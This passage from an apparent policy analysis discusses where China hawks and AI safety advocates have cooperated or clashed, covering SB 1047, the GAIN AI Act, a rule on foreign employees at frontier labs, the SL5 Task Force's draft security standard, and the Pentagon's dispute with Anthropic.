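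Causes that China hawks and safety advocates shared have failed for reasons other than disagreement between them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI bill with security requirements, because he thought it singled out large models without considering how people used them. In 2025 hawks and safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over China for advanced chips. Congress left it out of the annual defence act after Nvidia lobbied against it.

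The proposal to bar foreign employees from frontier models was abandoned, while the rest of the June 2026 executive order survived. This came closer to testing whether safety organisations would abandon a security measure over a nationality rule, but it provides little evidence because companies led the opposition.

Members of the SL5 Task Force have also been able to work together on a draft standard while the question about non-citizens remains open. In *Security*, Thiergart describes the task force as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. The task force's own account, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, counts more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at the labs and national security leaders.

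The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic is the closest thing to an actual break between China hawks and safety advocates. In March 2026, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military uses of its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that the company's reliance on staff with ties to China was among the department's concerns, according to Slashdot. It was one of several complaints, and the conflict might well have happened without it.

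The quarrel has nonetheless weakened a security measure that both camps want. Mahmood notes that the Pentagon's future standards will not cover labs that have stopped selling to it, so he would extend them to every American lab. If Congress agrees, the Pentagon will have to decide what the standards require of foreign employees, and hawks and safety advocates will no longer be able to support the same text while leaving that question open.
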